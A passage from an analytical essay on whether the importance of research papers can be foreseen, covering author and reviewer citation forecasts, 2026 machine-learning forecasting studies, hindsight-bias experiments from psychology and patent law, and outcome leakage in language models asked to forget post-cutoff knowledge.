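| | Own ranking: highest | Own ranking: lowest | Review score: highest | Review score: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
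| Accepted papers, average citations | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Accepted papers, 75th percentile | 21 | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| Rejected papers, average citations | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Rejected papers, 75th percentile | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Su and colleagues concluded that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. The table supports this for rejected papers, but the authors' advantage on accepted papers seems to depend largely on one paper, which received 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, while reviewers gave it a lower score than the authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, that paper adds at least 3.5 citations to the average of any group that contains it. Without it, the averages would be about 24 and 14 by the authors' ranking and 26 and 14 by the reviewers' scores. Spotting that paper was arguably the most useful thing the authors did, but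 one success can't show that authors are generally better at spotting such papers.

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author, and five had been ranked last by at least one author. The conference had rejected seven of the 22. A first-place ranking was still a weak predictor. Only about 4% of the papers that authors ranked first passed 100 citations, although this was around three times the share among papers ranked last.

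Authors may also help their predictions come true by presenting their favourite papers more often or building on them. The team found similar results after adjusting for self-citations and for how early authors had posted their papers, but ruling out every kind of promotion is hard. The method also can't compare one author's best paper with another's, and it excludes authors with a single submission.

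The authors in this survey had little reason to lie, but that would change if their rankings affected decisions. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), an earlier report on the same survey, tested a procedure that adjusts reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit the author's order. If an author prefers paper A to paper B, but reviewers gave A a 5 and B a 6, both scores become 5.5. The report recommends only limited uses, such as flagging doubtful decisions for a second look, because authors might manipulate the procedure.

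### Forecasts from titles and abstracts

In 2026 several groups tested whether software could do better. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trained a small network on nearly three million papers from the online archive arXiv. The network's only inputs are a paper's title, abstract and date. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used about 98,000 recent AI papers and added information about their authors and references. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,200 papers on image generation, time series forecasting and a family of attention methods that need less computation. It measured impact by combining citations, influential citations, media attention and stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The table gives rank correlations between forecast and outcome.

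| Study | Forecast | Papers published | Period | Best specialised method | General language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Jacobson | Citations | Early 2021 | Five years | 0.62 | Not tested |
| Li and Jacobson | Citations | Early 2024 | Two years | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Ajith and colleagues | Citations | October 2024 to September 2025 | One year | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Ding and colleagues | Combined impact | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | Up to the end of the study | Just over 0.5 | Below 0.25 |

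These correlations look much better than those of the NeurIPS reviewers, but the tasks are different. MIRAI ranks papers from every field on arXiv together, and papers in some fields get far more citations than papers in others. A model that can tell AI abstracts from mathematics abstracts can therefore score well even if it can't tell which AI papers are good. The NeurIPS reviewers had to distinguish between papers from one field, and comparisons among accepted papers left out the weaker ones that had been rejected.

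MIRAI was less successful, at 0.47, when Li and Jacobson used it to forecast PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from central papers. They explain that PageRank depends on what later happens to the citing papers, which is hard to infer from an abstract. The Atari paper's importance similarly depended on the later development of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Ajith and colleagues got their best result from an AI agent that spent 12 hours designing and testing its own forecasting methods. Its forecasts were still off by 4.3 citations on average, when the average paper received fewer than six. Data on the authors' and references' past citations gave a correlation of 0.37 on its own, while the title and abstract gave 0.46, so reputation doesn't fully explain why citations are predictable.

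FAME uses the direction in which a field is moving. It represents each paper as a point z and each topic as a path μ(t) that moves over time, and scores a new paper by

cos(z − μ(t), μ′(t))

where μ′(t) is the direction in which the topic is heading. The score is near 1 if the paper lies ahead of its topic on the current course and near −1 if it lies behind. This may work well for papers that continue a trend. The 2015 diffusion paper, which arrived when image generation was moving towards GANs, would probably have scored badly, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle delayed recognition.

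They also admit training FAME on older papers whose impact they had measured at the end of the study, not at the time of the supposed forecast. Someone making a real forecast in June 2024 would not have known how papers from that spring would fare. The language models received 30 examples with the same kind of information, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair, but all the scores may be too high.

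General language models did poorly in both comparisons, though today's best systems may do better. Li and Jacobson chose GPT-4o and Hermes 3 because the models' training data ended before the papers appeared, so it could not include the papers' outcomes. This requirement excluded newer models.

### Citations, patents and downloads

*SciImpact* covers outcomes closer to practical use. It tested language models on 215,928 pairs in which one item had clearly more impact than the other, usually at least twice as much. The models had to pick that item, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The time to each outcome ranged from a few months for best paper awards to decades for Nobel prizes. The citation pairs used papers from 2001 to 2020, with citations counted up to mid-2025.

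OpenAI's o4-mini judged 69% of the citation pairs and 77% of the award pairs correctly. It did worst on the outcomes nearest to deployment, with 60% of the pairs that compared citations in patents and 56% of those that compared downloads of AI models. A much smaller model that the team trained on the task scored 64% on both. The models did much better on Nobel prizes than on best paper awards, so familiarity may partly explain the high figure for awards.

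### What researchers will study next

A forecaster can also try to predict research that doesn't exist yet. Ajith and colleagues gave models the main references of a future paper and asked for its title and abstract. On a scale where 10 means essentially the same contribution, GPT-5 averaged 5.6, and an agent that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.9. Submitting one of the references as the answer scored 4.3. The references are a large hint, because knowing which earlier papers to combine is part of the discovery.

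The same researchers tried to forecast how much each of 202 topics' share of AI papers would change from one year to the next. Their best method accounted for 17% of the variation between topics. They tested only simple methods, such as extending past trends, so better forecasts may be possible.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the recent literature on a topic, asked for five research ideas, and looked for matching papers from the following three to four months. They repeated this for 52 topics and 12 starting dates. With the best way of presenting the literature, GPT-4.1 produced at least one idea that matched a later paper in 76% of the 624 cases. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, did so in 95%.

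The small model probably didn't have better foresight. Another model, rating the ideas without knowing the outcomes, found Qwen's considerably vaguer. Across the systems in that check, the vaguest ideas were matched about 41% of the time and the most specific about 21%. A forecast that somebody will work on making language models safer, for example, is almost certain to come true but identifies no particular paper. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from vagueness. A language model also decided what counted as a match, and when eight people judged matches in an earlier version of the study, they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

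### Choosing between proposals

Funders and laboratories have to judge research before anyone has done it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could judge AI safety research at this stage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, experienced safety researchers scored them, and models had to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers an estimated 53% of the time. Talking through disagreements and keeping only confident judgments raised this to 68%. Estimated agreement is 77% on the final test, which contains 92 pairs with clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Most others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each result has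 a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

TASTE measures agreement with experts. It includes no data on later outcomes, so it doesn't test forecasting, and the 2014 experiment gives some reason to doubt that expert preferences predict influence. A model that disagreed with the experts might even forecast influence better, though nothing suggests that it would.

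Machine judges also disagree. Li and Jacobson had Claude Haiku 4.5 write batches of 32 research ideas, then had either Haiku or MIRAI choose the best idea in each batch. GPT-5.4 preferred Haiku's choice in 62% of comparisons and MIRAI's in 22%. MIRAI almost always preferred its own choices, as expected. Finding out which ideas attract more citations will take years, and will be possible only if someone pursues them.

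### Short periods and rare successes

The longest citation forecast in the 2026 studies of new papers covers five years. For the diffusion paper of March 2015, such a forecast would have ended in March 2020, a few months before Ho and colleagues produced their high-quality images. One year after the Atari paper, nobody had yet published a language model trained with its method. Even a perfect forecast over these periods would have predicted only the papers' standing among researchers, not the later use of their methods in products.

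Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a forecast identifies the few papers that matter most. Suppose a forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with eventual importance, both follow bell-shaped distributions, and somebody uses the forecast to pick the 100 most promising papers out of 10,000. On average, the list would include three or four of the ten most important papers. That is far better than random selection, which would find an average of one in every ten such lists, and it would be useful to a funder able to support 100 projects. But about 96 of the 100 chosen papers would not be among the ten most important, and the list would miss more than half of those ten.

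## What knowing the outcome does to judgments of foreseeability

The reviewers, authors and computer programs that tried to forecast citations did so without access to the outcomes, but anyone who rereads the Atari paper today knows that its method went into ChatGPT. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how knowing an outcome changes people's opinions of how likely it was beforehand. They give the same description of events to people who know the outcome and people who don't, then compare their answers.

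### A war in Nepal

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975) describes some of the earliest of these experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their tactics, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group read only this. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been.

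| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so three of the four groups had read a false ending, but it still raised their estimates of how likely that ending was. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different stories. The reported ending raised the average estimate in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

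The effect can also be expressed by converting the probabilities to odds and dividing:

effect = [p after / (1 − p after)] / [p before / (1 − p before)]

For a British victory this gives (0.572 / 0.428) / (0.338 / 0.662) = 2.6. The average over all 24 comparisons was about 2, so reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds readers gave it. The increase tended to be largest for unlikely outcomes.

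The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those who had read no ending gave it 4.28. Readers of old papers can also easily give more weight to details that fit the outcome they know. In its April 2017 announcement of the sentiment unit, OpenAI suggested a larger network and a broader collection of text, among other things. Someone who knows the GPT models will notice those two suggestions and skim the others, although nothing distinguished them at the time.

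In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still higher than those of uninformed students in 13 of 16 cases, by an average of 9.2 points. The students did better at ignoring the ending of the Gurkha story, which Fischhoff could attribute only to sampling error. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other, uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed too high in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. Anyone who now says that the NIPS reviewers of 2017 should have recognised the importance of the Atari paper is also trying to judge how something looked to people who did not know the outcome.

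Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of real forecasts. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. More of the events they had called very unlikely occurred than their estimates implied, but they remembered calling almost none of those events very unlikely.

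### Research results and inventions

In *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found the same effect when people judged how predictable scientific results were. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues describe the design in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023). All participants read how some experiments worked, then some read the results while others considered the same results as hypothetical. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment.

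This is closer to machine learning than a colonial war is, but it concerns the result of an experiment, not its later importance. A reader may have expected attention to improve translation scores without foreseeing its use in chat assistants. Hindsight can make both seem predictable, and it is easy to mistake having foreseen the result for having foreseen its importance.

Patent cases involve a related judgment, because an inventor in the United States can get a patent only if the invention would not have been obvious, at the time, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Gregory Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, had mock jurors decide such cases. All of them read about the field, earlier inventions and the problem the inventor was working on, and some also read a sentence describing the solution. Mandel's later article *A Nonobvious Comparison* combines these results with those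 of a repeat study. For a product for teaching baseball, 34% of the jurors who did not know the solution considered the invention obvious, compared with 71% of those who knew it. For a fishing lure, tested only in the earlier study, the figures were 23% and 54%.

Mandel gave some jurors instructions that explained the bias and told them to avoid it, but the instructions made no significant difference. Neither did the tests that American courts had developed for deciding whether an invention was obvious.

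These gaps are unusually large, perhaps partly because the two groups had somewhat different tasks. Jurors who had read the solution judged a specific idea, while the others had to judge whether somebody would have found a solution that they themselves might not have thought of. But courts face the same difficulty, since a judge always sees the invention before deciding whether it was obvious.

Peer reviewers are also subject to hindsight bias. The reviewer who called the Atari paper a trivial extension had just read a full description of the method, like Mandel's jurors who knew the solution. Reviewers in 2017 didn't know how important a paper would become, but they judged its novelty after seeing the solution. The reviewer may still have been right, and the experiments are only a reason to give the word "trivial" less weight than a reviewer's list of specific earlier papers.

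People overestimate how much others can see even when no time has passed. Mandel describes an experiment in which participants tapped the rhythms of well-known songs for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to identify half the songs, but the listeners identified 3%. The tappers could presumably hear the melody in their heads. Someone who knows how developers trained ChatGPT has a similar advantage over the first readers of the Atari paper, and may find that knowledge just as hard to set aside.

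### How large the bias is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 such studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the estimate. It calculated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, and in some situations would change nobody's. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two analyses agree fairly well.

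A difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who don't. If knowing the outcome had no effect, the figure would be 50%. The bias was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, which are more like the history of a research paper.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. According to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. According to FORRT's entry on the 1977 paper, they also repeated one of its experiments on scientific results with 608 people and found a difference of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication also titled *Hindsight Bias*, found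 no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, which may come from the same project, because both works also studied depressive symptoms and report the result in nearly the same words.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the work that followed his paper, concludes that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings. The failed replications cast some doubt on how reliably a short story about strangers produces it, but they don't outweigh the two large bodies of studies. It is reasonable to expect some hindsight bias in anyone's account of a famous paper, but not to assume that the bias explains the whole account.

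### "I said it", "it had to happen", "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three components that can occur separately. People may misremember what they predicted, believe the outcome was inevitable, or believe they could have foreseen it. Statements about the papers in the earlier cases include possible examples of all three.

We can show that someone has misremembered only by comparing the memory with an earlier record. Bahdanau recalls declaring recurrent networks dead as soon as he saw the Transformer paper. Hindsight can distort this kind of memory, but no document from 2017 confirms or refutes his account. The same is true of Karpathy's memory that he always doubted games would lead to general intelligence.

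People can believe an outcome was inevitable without believing that anyone could have foreseen it. Bahdanau expressed something like a belief in inevitability when he called the attention mechanism nearly obvious once GPUs were fast enough, and so did Christiano when he wrote that others would certainly have developed RLHF. Either may be right, but Roese and Vohs report that people believe an outcome was inevitable more strongly when a better story connects it to a cause, and that people looking back tend to settle on one cause where there were many. "Atari clips led to ChatGPT" is a good story with a single cause, but it omits GPT-3, the Transformer, the contractors who wrote and ranked replies, and the decision to offer the model as a free chat page.

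Sutskever's statement that his team immediately saw the value of the Transformer belongs to the third component, since it is a claim about what particular people understood. It might be accurate, as OpenAI built GPT within a year. Ho has said that he did not immediately see the value of diffusion, and Kelcey has said the same about the Transformer.

Motives also affect these statements. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel responsible for a bad outcome tend to say that they could not have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. Christiano was answering critics who blamed his work for speeding up AI, and he is less responsible if, as he believes, others would have done the work anyway. People describing their own successes have an incentive to say that they foresaw them.

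### Learning from an outcome, and blaming people for it

People should change their minds when they learn how something turned out. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 was unsure whether methods like the one in the Atari paper had a 5% or a 20% chance of becoming important, and thought both figures equally likely. The overall estimate would be 12.5%. After one such method succeeds, the higher figure becomes four times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate for the next similar method should rise to

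0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%

Fischhoff acknowledged that the students in his first experiment might have been doing ordinary learning, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. His other two experiments are better evidence of bias because the students had to say what they or others would have thought without knowing the outcome, so any influence of the outcome was an error. Roese and Vohs likewise treat knowledge of an outcome as useful for current and future decisions but misleading when people use it to judge what someone should have known earlier.

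Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. Their participants read about medical decisions, such as whether to perform an operation with a known risk of death, and rated the same decision as better if the patient survived. They knew the risk in both versions, so they did not need to reconstruct it.

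If a reviewer had given the Atari paper a 5% chance of ever being useful in a product, hindsight bias would make us think the true chance had been much higher. Outcome bias would make us think the reviewer had been careless, even if we agreed that 5% was a sensible estimate. But if the estimate was right, one in twenty such papers succeeds, so this paper's success is very weak evidence about the reviewer's judgment. The only fair test is to compare many of the reviewer's estimates with the outcomes.

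People make the same mistake when they judge failures. Working on GANs in 2017 was a good decision given the evidence at the time, despite the later success of diffusion models.

### Biased judgments of foreseeable events

An event may have been foreseeable even if people exaggerate how foreseeable it was. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, the highest of the four outcomes. Those who knew the British had won gave it 57.2%. They exaggerated, but someone who says today that the British were the favourites agrees with the students who didn't know the outcome. Similarly, about a third of Mandel's jurors thought the baseball invention obvious without having seen it.

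The bias affects how people judge the evidence that was available in 2014 or 2017, but it doesn't change that evidence. If a researcher now says the Transformer's success was 90% certain by the end of 2017, the experiments suggest that the researcher would have given a lower figure at the time. They can't show whether that figure would have been 80% or 20%, because the average shift in an experiment is a poor guide to any one person's shift, and the researcher's confidence may have been justified to begin with.

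Documents from the time can help with this. The reviewer who predicted in 2017 that the Transformer would have an almost instant impact on language processing could not have been influenced by hindsight, so the record supports much of what people now say about its use in language. Neither the Atari paper nor its reviews mention language models, so they don't support the idea that the paper obviously led to chat assistants.

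### Writing out how things could have gone otherwise

Fischhoff's 2025 review finds that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct earlier points of view might reduce it. The best-known technique is to have people explain how a different outcome could have happened. Slovic and Fischhoff found that this reduced the bias about scientific results but didn't remove it. Roese and Vohs describe physicians who likewise showed less bias about a diagnosis after giving a reason each of several competing diagnoses might have been correct.

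Trying to think of too many alternatives can make them seem less likely. In an experiment that Munnich and colleagues describe, people who listed two thoughts about a different ending to the Gurkha war came to see that ending as more likely. People who had to list ten saw it as less likely, apparently because they took their difficulty in thinking of ten as a sign that it was implausible. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three alternatives.

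It is uncertain how well the technique works. Roese and Vohs call it consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on the whole, report smaller effects. That overall result may combine useful techniques with useless ones, such as warnings. In two experiments with 112 online workers and 166 students, Munnich and colleagues had everyone explain an alternative result, for example why watching more television at a young age might lower the risk of language delay. They found little hindsight bias and suspected that the explaining had removed it, but the experiments can't confirm this because no group skipped that step.

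One can write out realistic alternatives for the earlier cases. With better hardware, large recurrent networks without attention might have stayed ahead in translation for years. A chat assistant trained to imitate good conversations might have become so popular that few companies bothered with human comparisons. Somebody might have found a reliable way to train GANs before Ho tried the simplified objective. None of these alternatives required anything strange, and each would have left a now-famous paper as one of many respectable ones from its year.

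### Judges who don't know, and forecasts made in advance

A more reliable remedy is to use judges who don't know the outcome. Mandel (2007), in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, proposed splitting patent decisions so that jurors judge obviousness before they learn what the invention was. This works for something like a fishing lure, which jurors can understand without special training. Judging a machine learning paper takes specialised knowledge. To judge the Transformer this way, someone would need to know the field as it stood in May 2017 but not what happened afterwards, and nearly everyone with that expertise knows how important the Transformer became.

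Collecting forecasts before the results exist avoids hindsight bias. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in 2019 that researchers should do this routinely, and they helped set up an online platform for it. If experts record what they expect from an experiment, readers can later tell whether the result was surprising. A finding of no effect also becomes more interesting if most experts had predicted an effect.

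These forecasts usually concern the result of a study that will finish within months or a few years. A conference could ask its reviewers a longer-term question, such as how likely it is that a widely used product will rely on a paper's method within ten years. But scoring the answers would take some care because successes are so rare. A common score is the average squared error:

score = average of (forecast probability − result)²

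where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower scores are better. Suppose again that five of the 679 papers at NIPS 2017 became central. Someone who gave every paper the same 0.7% chance would score 0.0073, which looks almost perfect. A brilliant forecaster who gave 30% to each of 20 papers, including all five successes, and 0% to the rest would score 0.0056. The conference would have to compare forecasters with each other and with the base rate, since the raw scores would make everyone look good. It would also have to wait until 2027 to score the class of 2017.

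### Why a language model can't just forget

A language model could in principle be the ideal judge of foreseeability, because its developers can choose its training data. But the models people normally use are trained on text up to a recent date, so when someone asks one to forecast the influence of a 2017 paper, its training data already contains the answer. The obvious remedy for this problem, called outcome leakage, is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date.

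*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested that remedy on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one task, a model had to assume a particular date and list notable papers from earlier that year. For deep learning, one date was 1 July 2014, so a model would have failed if it named Bahdanau's attention paper, which appeared that September.

| Share of answers with at least one paper from on or after the date | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
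|---|---|---|---|
| Date given, no further instruction | 82% | 66% | 78% |
| Explicit instruction not to use later information | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| Model checks its own answer and may redo it | 81% | 40% | 39% |

*ExAnte* also describes the measure as a share of the listed papers, but the percentages fit a share of answers. The explicit instruction made almost no difference for two of the models, and Claude did worse with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a paper's date is a minor detail in the training text compared with its content, so the models learn that a paper is important without reliably learning when it appeared.

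Instructions worked better on some other tasks. When GPT-4o predicted a share price a year ahead, they cut the proportion of answers suspiciously close to the real price from 87% to 7%. Newer models may also follow such instructions better. But while leakage is easy to detect when a model names a paper that did not yet exist, it is much harder to detect in an opinion. A model that reads the Transformer paper's abstract and calls it promising may have judged the text well, or it may have been influenced by thousands of later pages that praise the paper. The answer would look the same in both cases, and asking the model for its reasons wouldn't reliably show which was true. Those pages are also biased, because people who write about an event afterwards, including on Wikipedia, tend to make it look more foreseeable than it was.

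### Models trained on text from before a date

The alternative is to train a new model only on text from before the date. Two projects from 2026 do this. Talkie was trained on text published before 1931, so researchers can use it to study how surprising later events and inventions would have looked to a reader of that time. They can't use it to judge a paper on neural networks, because its training text contains nothing about computers. DatedGPT is a series of small models whose training text stops at the end of successive years from 2013 to 2024. Its developers made it mainly for financial forecasting, where a model is useless for testing a trading strategy if its training text includes share prices from the test period.

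The DatedGPT model whose training data ends in 2016 has the right cutoff for the Transformer and Atari papers, which both appeared in June 2017. Its main weakness is that it has only 1.3 billion weights, slightly fewer than GPT-2, and even most of the leading models did poorly on the 2026 test of safety proposals. Cutoffs are also hard to enforce, because a web page from 2015 may contain a paragraph that somebody added in 2019. Later knowledge can enter, too, if developers use examples from a newer model to teach a model to answer questions.

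Researchers could use a stronger model of this kind to repeat Fischhoff's first experiment on the papers of 2017. They would first decide which papers count as central, so that they couldn't adjust the list afterwards. They would then show the model the abstracts of all 679 papers accepted at NIPS that year, without names and, where possible, in their originally submitted form. For many pairs of abstracts, the model would choose the method that engineers were more likely to be using in ten years, and these choices would produce a ranking. A second model of the same size and design, trained on text up to 2024, would rank the papers in the same way. The difference between the two rankings would measure how much knowing the outcome had changed the judgment. With a series like DatedGPT, researchers could also see in which year the Transformer paper began to rise in the rankings.

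One conference would provide little evidence. A model that ranked papers at random would have a 19% chance of placing at least one of the Transformer and Atari papers in the top tenth, and a 1% chance of placing both there. The researchers would need to use papers from many years and check how highly the model ranked capsule networks and other disappointments.

If a model that had read nothing written after 2016 consistently ranked the later successes near the top, the text available at the time must have contained signs of their importance. A ranking in the middle would be less conclusive, because the signs might have been missing or the model might have been too weak to recognise them.
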